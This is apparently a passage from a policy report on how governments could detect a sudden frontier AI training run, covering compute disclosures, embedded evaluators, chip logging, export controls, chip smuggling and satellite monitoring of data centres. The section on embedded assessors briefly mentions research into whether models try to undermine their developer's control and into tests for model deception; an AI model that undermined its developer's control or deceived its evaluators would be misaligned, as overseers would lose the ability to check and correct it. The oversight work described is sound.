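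An outside auditor would check all this. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the task into two checks. The first is that the chips in the log did what the company says, and the second is that the company has no other chips doing something else. For a company that owns its chips, the second check can start from purchase records, electricity use and site visits. Public estimates of chip sales are too rough to help much.

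Dean and Larsen estimated a 6% error under thorough auditing by reasoning about what the extra measures would catch, and nobody appears to have tested the estimate on a real company's records. They published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any one detail. The 6% is therefore best read as a target for a good audit.

#### A rise between two disclosures

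Suppose a company owns 2 million H100-equivalents and divides them as in the right-hand column of the table. It publishes figures for 1 to 14 March and for 15 to 28 March, each a week after the period ends so that the auditor has time to check them. On 18 March it takes 400,000 chips from customers and puts them all on one training run. Its capabilities share rises overnight from 20% to 40%.

At 40% utilisation, the run performs 4 × 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. It passes 10^26 FLOP after about 7.2 days, on 25 March, and the company then returns the chips to its customers. Because the higher share lasted only about half of the two-week period, the published average is 20 + 20 × 7.2 ÷ 14, or about 30%. The public sees this figure on 4 April, ten days after the run ended.

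A rise of ten percentage points would exceed an error of six, but only narrowly. Customers would have noticed slower service in March, and the disclosure would explain why.

The same schedule works better for a longer run. If the company kept training on the 400,000 chips until the run reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4, the run would last 36 days and end on 23 April. The disclosure on 4 April would show an average capabilities share of about 36%, which would warn officials 19 days before the run ended.

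Most of the delay comes from the publishing schedule. The log would record the run, its owner and its chips from the first hour, so an auditor with continuous access could see it the same day. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs using the most compute and find out what they are for. This would also catch a run on chips reassigned from experiments, which the published categories would miss.

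A company could try to make one large run look like many small ones. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that an observer with a cloud provider's information could probably detect developers who divide or modify their work to escape regulation. On a privately owned cluster, an auditor would have to get that information from the developer's own network and scheduling software, and make sure it was complete.

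Publication is voluntary so far, but companies could make it binding. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include a commitment to publish in the safety frameworks that California requires, so that breaking it would violate state law. They propose later moving the disclosure to financial reports or a dedicated regulation, with stronger penalties for false figures. Google's parent company and Meta are both publicly traded and already answer to investors for what they report.

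A law could also limit the share of compute that a developer uses for each purpose. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that must use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes. Suddenly moving chips from customers to training would then break the law. The remaining 5% could still support a large run. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 33 days.

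### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working in the company's offices does not have to wait for the next disclosure. METR's staff began to get this access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that six of them have company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

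A study that METR published in November gives an idea of how much an outsider may learn from such work. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

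METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that best supported them. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

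That power would probably cover information about a sudden run. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and a statement that it had moved 300,000 chips to a new model on 3 March would contain both. METR might be able to publish only that it had learned something important about the pace of development and that Anthropic had removed the details. An alert official who read this would know to ask for them, but might not read it until weeks after the run had finished.

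OpenAI chose a more limited arrangement. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They include Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how models behave.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
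| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved copies of the model, its attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run |
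| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of most of these projects. None of the four appears to cover how OpenAI allocates its chips. METR's project comes closest because METR will examine one very large run in detail, but the agreement limits METR to that run. If OpenAI started a larger run the next week, METR's staff might hear of it informally but would have no right to investigate it.

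The conditions on publication would also delay a warning. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The first sign of a sudden run that an assessor would notice is probably engineers complaining that their experiments have stopped, and Apollo could not publish those complaints until it met one of these requirements. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

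Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter terms. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include any model trained in a secret run. OpenAI decides whether Transluce's staff can see more, although Transluce can report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so the board could learn of something that the public and the government did not.

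In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the new programme far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

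#### Could an evaluator warn a government?

An evaluator who saw a developer suddenly move chips to a new model might not be free to tell an official. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that resident evaluators would "report incidents", but he did not say to whom, and such a move is not an incident in the usual sense. Neither company appears to have published any term that requires, or clearly allows, evaluators to tell an authority about a large run.

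The law may not protect resident evaluators who report concerns. SB 53's special protection for employees leaves out contractors, so it probably doesn't cover a METR researcher based at Anthropic. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the California Attorney General, but the assessors work for other organisations, so their rights depend on their own agreements. A state could protect resident evaluators by extending its whistleblower law to them and naming an agency for them to contact.

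Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry, since some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and share a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

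Personal ties are a serious problem when the evaluator has to judge whether a model is safe. They matter less for detecting a sudden run, because whether 400,000 chips are working on one job is a question of fact that leaves little room for a friendly interpretation. Chan and Huamani also report that METR accepts no payment from the companies, though the companies do give it access and free use of their models. The more serious objection here is that a company could withdraw access just before it started a run, although this would be a warning to outsiders if they knew the evaluators had been forced to leave.

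These programmes also began at two companies where self-owned clusters are less of a problem, because the companies' cloud providers could already notice some changes. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced resident evaluators with similar access.

### Records made by the machines

Employees can be misled, and a company can falsify its own logs. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, therefore proposes that the chips themselves keep a record, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.)

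Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights (the model parameters) in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights. Any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it, so the log reveals nothing about the model. The developer would also keep a full record of each training run, with the training code, data, settings and copies of the model saved along the way.

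Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to show which declared run each fingerprint in the logs came from. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check that training from one saved copy produces the next. Shavit also wanted authorities to track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

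A small sample of chips is enough to find a large run. If a secret run used a tenth of the owner's chips, and each of those had logged at least one fingerprint, a random sample of 30 chips would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of missing it. If the run used only one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a similar chance of missing it.

Repeating part of the training costs more. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s can perform in about three days at 40% utilisation, for roughly $1.4 million in rent. The results will not match the original exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and that order varies between runs. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

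Shavit's scheme was meant to let a developer prove that it had followed a rule, and it suits that purpose better than early warning. An inspector who came once a month could easily arrive after a ten-day run had ended. The chips would also need built-in software that their owner could not alter, so authorities would have to update or replace many chips now in use.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested part of the idea, the checking of training records, on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their methods caught the ways of faking a record that earlier researchers had described. Nobody appears to have tried the whole scheme on a frontier developer's cluster.

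A more recent trial shows that an outsider can check something on a company's machines without either side revealing its secrets. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the trial, a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported on in August 2026. The test relied on hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies exactly which software it is running. AVERI and Google first approved the code. AVERI's questions and Google's weights then entered a sealed part of Google's computers in encrypted form, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

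AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. Both evaluations concerned the behaviour of a small, finished model. Detecting a sudden run with the same technique would require certifying what hundreds of thousands of chips were doing, including any the owner had not mentioned.

Other proposals would confirm that a cluster is only doing inference, for cases where the worry is that its owner will switch it to training. Inspectors could attach taps, devices that record traffic, to the network cables. They could also recompute a sample of the outputs to check that the machines were running the declared model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that such measures might take around a year to put in place. Because they would have to be running before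 a sudden training run began, a government could not wait for a crisis to start setting them up.

### Secrets, security, cost and false alarms

An authority could estimate how soon a run would pass a threshold from the size and start date of the largest job. Companies have good reason to keep these details secret, because a competitor could use them to estimate when the model would appear and how good it might be, but the authority would not need to publish them.

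Companies can also publish some information and report the rest only to the regulator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) weighs the benefits and limits of disclosing several categories of information about models in internal use, and considers how to reduce the risks. Its framework is intended for both public documents and the private reports that new laws require. A daily chip count would belong in the private reports, and two-week averages could be public.

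Security is a harder problem, because a log of every job, with its code and data, would be a valuable target for spies, as would the people allowed to read it. OpenAI vets the staff that Transluce sends and supplies their computers. This is sensible, but it also gives the company some control over who watches it. A company could reduce the danger by keeping the detailed log on its own systems and sending out only the totals, but an authority would then depend on the auditor to confirm that the totals came from a complete log.

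Auditors would cost little compared with the chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, a fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents is worth about $96 million a day. Fifty auditors at half a million dollars each would cost $25 million a year, or about six hours of the fleet's time. Technical measures could cost much more, because any that slowed the machines by 1% would waste nearly $1 million a day. So owners will probably resist encryption and network taps more strongly than an audit.

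False alarms are certain, because leading laboratories carry out large runs as a normal part of their work. Fleet growth also causes them. A fleet that grows 2.6-fold in a year gains almost 4% in two weeks. If all the new chips went to research, a research share of 20% would rise to about 23% without the company taking any chips from its customers. An authority that investigated every three-point rise would waste a lot of time.

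It could instead ask about any job that occupied more than, say, a tenth of a fleet for over a day. That would catch the run in the March example on its second day. It would also catch most ordinary training runs of that size, perhaps several a year at each large laboratory. The company could answer in minutes if each one led only to a call to ask what the run was for and when it would end. But if exceeding the threshold automatically stopped the job, a mistake could leave hundreds of thousands of chips idle, so much stronger evidence would be needed to justify the rule.

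## Sites abroad and what can be observed from outside

An auditor or resident evaluator can look inside a cluster only if the owner agrees or a law requires it. American and European officials will rarely get that access at a data centre in the Middle East or China, so they have to rely on laws that still apply to a developer or its chips abroad, and on what anyone can observe from outside.

How far those laws reach depends on who is training the model. An American company may rent or build a foreign site, perhaps because it can get electricity there sooner than at home. A foreign company or government may use its own site in its own country.

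| What the law applies to | American company at a foreign site | Foreign company or state at its own site |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under US state laws | Largely the same duties as at home | Uncertain for a company, none for a state |
| The developer, under the EU AI Act | Duties if it sells the model in the EU | The same for a company, none for a state's own military model |
| The chips, under US export controls | A licence for some destinations | A licence for some destinations, but only for chips under US control |
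| The operator of the site | Local law and the terms of any licence | Local law and the terms of any licence |

California's definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the chips are. A company such as OpenAI should therefore have the same duties for a run in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as for one in Texas. It would not have to tell California that the run had begun in either place. If the company set up a separate firm under UAE law to carry out the run, California might have to show that its law covered that firm.

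A Chinese company that trains a model at home could have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in the EU. New York's law could apply if the company offered the model there, although the state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. None of these laws requires a foreign government to tell anyone about a model it trains for its own use.

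### The export-control route

Under American export controls, a seller needs a licence from BIS to ship chips above certain performance levels to some countries, and an owner may also need one to send them on to another country. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the UAE, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

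An export licence for chips depends mainly on who will receive them, where, and for which customers. A sudden training run need not change any of these. A licensed data centre in the UAE could switch all its chips from serving customers to one training job without anything crossing a border or anyone having to apply for a new licence.

Even the facts on the licence are hard to check later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rely on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or by combining weaker chips. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities.

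The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, tried to set conditions for foreign data centres. It left the United States and 18 close allies largely free to buy advanced chips and limited how many most other countries could import. A company could exceed those limits by becoming a validated end user, a buyer the bureau had approved in advance.

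A company based in the United States or one of the allied countries could get a single approval for sites in most of the world. It then had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. Other companies could apply for approval country by country, for up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

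Approved companies had to make their sites meet a high US government security standard for cloud systems, vet their staff and limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers. They also had to report on their chips, because the bureau had no other way to tell whether they were staying within the geographic limits.

Such reports would have given officials a list of the foreign sites able to carry out a very large training run. Like any report on cluster size, they would not have shown when a run began, and a site with 320,000 H100s can pass 10^26 FLOP in nine days at 40% utilisation. The rule's warning to cloud providers was about training, but officials would have heard of a run only if someone needed a licence.

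No data centre ever had to meet these conditions. According to the law firm Covington (2025), companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until 25 January 2026 for some of the security commitments. On 13 May, two days before the first deadline, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

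The Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) says even allies would have had to invest more in American data centres before buying large quantities. A worldwide permit requirement would at least have let officials attach reporting terms to every big foreign cluster of American chips.

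Three days after the withdrawal, the department invited American companies to form consortia and sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as one half of a strategy that also tightens the review of chip sales, and notes that the packages may carry American security standards. Contracts for these packages could include a duty to report large training runs, but no general rule requires such a duty.

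The remaining US controls are licences for particular destinations, with whatever terms officials attach, and the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies. An operator in the UAE can let a customer start a training run of any size without informing the US government, unless its licence requires notice.

### Smuggled chips

A licence does not help with chips that their owner obtained illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest of the median is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so it depends heavily on judgement.

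Other estimates are compatible with this range, though they measure different things. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. The SemiAnalysis estimate of perhaps a million H100-equivalents or more would be in the upper half of Epoch AI's range.

Trade statistics can provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At an assumed $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 90,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap supports the case for smuggling but doesn't prove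 an amount.

The median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's count, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

One owner with all 660,000 smuggled chips in a single well-connected cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in 4.4 days at 40% utilisation. But the chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes a single large run much harder. It also means no foreign government has a list of who could attempt a smaller run.

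### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would let officials check a chip's location after export. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another chip could reply in its place.

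CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares this method with inventories, video checks and other ways to find a chip. It recommends using timed signals and following up suspicious results with physical inspections. This would be expensive but feasible, and the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also stresses that the method has significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

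The signals reveal little until the chips are running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, notes that officials would see little of chips in transit or in a warehouse. Remote video inspections could cover that period, but an owner might stage them or generate false footage with AI.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including audits and timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, because an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection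 is sound, and the department could address it by requiring random audits in its rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them. Foster does not have this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

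The bill is not yet law. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) predicted that it would be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if Congress passed the bill this month, the department could wait until December 2027 to require the checks.

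A separate bill would reward people who report illegal exports to BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously in May (Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A warehouse worker or broker may well notice a diverted shipment before any technical check detects it.

Location checks would help against a sudden run only when an owner gathers chips from several countries to build a bigger cluster. A chip that stays in its approved building passes every check, whatever it is computing. The checks also don't cover chips that Huawei makes in China.

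### From a satellite image to computing capacity

An observer who cannot track the chips can still look for the buildings that house them. AI chips give off so much heat that most modern data centres need large cooling units outside or on the roof. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation also help distinguish such a building from a warehouse.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute turns a picture of this equipment into an estimate of computing capacity. It begins by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the amount of heat that each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

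IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the equipment overhead accounts for everything in the server racks except the AI chips. The institute then converts the number of chips to H100-equivalents.

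Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry's standard rates of three gallons a minute per cooling ton and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts), within 1% of the estimate from the image.

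Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power. Other equipment uses about 0.74 watts for every watt used by Google's chips, which leaves 237 ÷ 1.74 = 136 MW for the chips. Epoch AI infers which chip generations are probably installed from what Google was buying about three months before each building opened. It then estimates the site's computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents.

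Estimates of a site's computing capacity based on its power use depend heavily on the type of chip. Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, uses 170 MW, about 70% as much as Omaha. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at only 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of Omaha's, because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. An observer who judged the site by its cooling towers and assumed the wrong chips would misestimate its capacity by a factor of nearly two.

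The cooling model adds its own error. The true cooling capacity could in theory be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4. It adjusted the model to fit some of those reference figures, so they are not a fully independent check. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

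An error of a factor of 1.4 in the capacity estimate would change the warning time moderately. At 40% utilisation, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 36 days to pass 10^26 FLOP. This would fall to 26 days if the true capacity were 1.4 times higher, or rise to 50 days if it were 1.4 times lower. The estimate is accurate enough to put Horinger on a list of sites to watch.

Finding the sites is harder. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 MW are easy to miss, and some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

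A government that wanted to hide its computing capacity could spread it across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs only about 6 MW. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. Slow links between them would hold back pretraining, which would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 10% utilisation. The clusters would be much better suited to reinforcement learning. The computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 2.3 MW two years later.

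### Permits, power connections and shipments

Where governments publish building and air-quality permits, an observer may learn the planned number of buildings and generators before construction starts. American local authorities often put these permits online. Other countries vary widely in what they publish, and a secretive government can withhold the permits.

Public documents need checking against images. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, with satellite images taken during construction. The builder, Khazna, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. At SpaceXAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits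 for 15.

Power connections give a rough upper limit on what a site can run. In Memphis, the local utility published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation in the images was about the same size as the larger one, so the federation's analyst inferred another 150 MW, which matched what the utility said it would supply. Counting the cooling equipment gave a much wider range for the site, about 200 to 500 MW.

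Shipments can reveal capacity even earlier, because chips usually cross a border some months before they are in use. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing capacity. Customs records list goods and their values, so they show that a country is building up its stock of chips more reliably than they show which data centre received them. The Malaysian figures suggest that smugglers can also keep chips out of these records.

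### What the images of Horinger show

The evidence for Horinger's growth comes from seven high-resolution images, together with local announcements and estimates of chip supply.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 41,000 |
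| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Official completion filing for Building 2 in September, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 under construction in August 2026 | 141,000 |

A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Analysts also look for water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 they saw none at Building 4, where a crane was still standing, and concluded that the building was not yet running at full capacity.

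These methods give plenty of notice of new capacity. The first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and anyone who saw Building 6 under construction in August 2026 had about 18 months before its expected opening. A government can use that time to prepare inspections, negotiate or build up its own capacity.

A sudden run gives no such notice. When Epoch AI updated its page on Horinger on 6 November 2026, the latest image of the site was 78 days old. The site could have completed two consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Daily images would hardly help, because the fans turn whether the chips are training a model or running one for users.

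Another Chinese site shows how much depends on the owner's plans. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode (2026) reports that it plans to use them only for inference. Judging by the capacity Epoch AI expects from the same type of chip at Horinger, they would provide nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents in total. If DeepSeek decided to use them for training instead and the network were fast enough, they could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days.

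### Can heat or electricity reveal a change of use?

Thermal satellite images record heat, which follows a site's power use more closely than the reflected sunlight recorded in ordinary satellite pictures. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, Lagonsin (2026) describes an image of a bitcoin mining site that shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images can show when a site moves from construction to operation, often days or weeks before the owner announces it.

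That claim is plausible, although it comes from the seller. When a site starts up, its heat output rises from almost nothing to a great deal. Switching a finished site from inference to training changes its heat output much less. If Horinger followed the pattern that Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured in inference and training clusters, its peak power would rise from about 134 MW to 165 MW.

A difference of 31 MW might show up in a thermal image, but more customers, newly installed servers or a run of hot days could also increase the heat at the cooling towers. If the owner switched from many experiments to one large training run, the chips would be busy before and after, and the heat might hardly change. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal images of working data centres to future research, and neither SatVu's claim nor the Texas image is a test of whether such images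 can identify a workload.

Electricity data would be better evidence, since a meter runs continuously. Hourly readings could show that a site's power use had stopped rising and falling with its users' daily activity, although power use may vary little over the day at a site that serves customers in many time zones. Detecting the brief dips in power use during pretraining would take several readings a second, and an operator could smooth out the dips with batteries.

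The main obstacle is access to power data. The utility has the hourly figures, and perhaps only the operator has more frequent ones. An American regulator could seek legal power to obtain these figures for a site in Tennessee, but China's grid company has no reason to share Horinger's meter readings with the US government. Intelligence agencies may be able to get such data, or intercept messages about a planned run, but outsiders cannot tell how reliably they can do so. Judging from public evidence, a change in heat or power use at a foreign site is at most a reason to ask questions.

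### What the United States and China tell each other

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The two governments now have a place to ask each other questions, but nothing published so far appears to oblige either to disclose a training run, the size of a cluster or the existence of an unreleased model.

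An incident channel would be most useful after something had gone wrong, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, and by then the model would already be in use. American officials could also use the channel to ask about unusual activity at Horinger, but Chinese officials could decline to answer, and the Americans would have no way to check a denial.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory through every resale, because data centres are too easy to hide. Under a mutual verification agreement, each government would know roughly how many chips the other had and could ask about any that were missing. Tracking China's chips would require records from Huawei and its manufacturers as well as from Nvidia, and neither side could be sure of finding chips that smugglers had already moved.

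Satellite images could then help confirm the declared sites. The Federation of American Scientists suggests them as one layer of verification for a future agreement, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses images to check nuclear commitments. Satellite images would also be useful for finding a large site that a government had left off its list.

The two governments would also have to promise to notify each other before starting any run above an agreed size, so that each learns of a sudden run in time. The existing channel could carry the message within minutes. But the promise would be only as reliable as their ability to detect unannounced runs. To detect them, each country would have to let the other's inspectors or recording devices into its largest clusters, which might take around a year to arrange.

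## From first sign to official response: four cases

Suppose a company or government moves 100,000 H100-equivalents to one training run. Managers decide on the run only the day before it begins, so no outsider hears of a plan beforehand. At 40% utilisation, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 of training and 10^26 on day 29, when the developer stops the run and begins to use the model.

The table applies the rules to four kinds of holder. It assumes that everyone obeys the law but sends each notice as late as the law allows.

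| Holder | First notice required | Status of the rule | Recipient | Latest date | Warning time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory, own cluster, internal use only | Summary of risk from internal use (California) | In force | Office of Emergency Services | About day 120 | None |
| The same laboratory | Quarterly notice of large runs (federal) | Proposed in 2024, never adopted; order behind it rescinded | Bureau of Industry and Security | About day 90 | None |
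| US start-up, American cloud provider | AI Act notification, if it plans to sell the model in the EU | In force | European Commission | Day 13 | 16 days |
| The same start-up, with no plans for the EU | Transparency report (California) | In force | The public | Day of release | None |
| Foreign company, American cloud provider | AI Act notification, if it plans to sell the model in the EU | In force | European Commission | Day 13 | 16 days |
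| The same foreign company | Cloud provider's report on a foreign customer | Proposed in 2024, never adopted; order behind it rescinded | Commerce Department | Day 15 | 14 days |
| Foreign company, own site | AI Act notification, if it plans to sell the model in the EU | In force | European Commission | Day 13 | 16 days |
| Foreign government, own site and own use | None | – | – | – | None |

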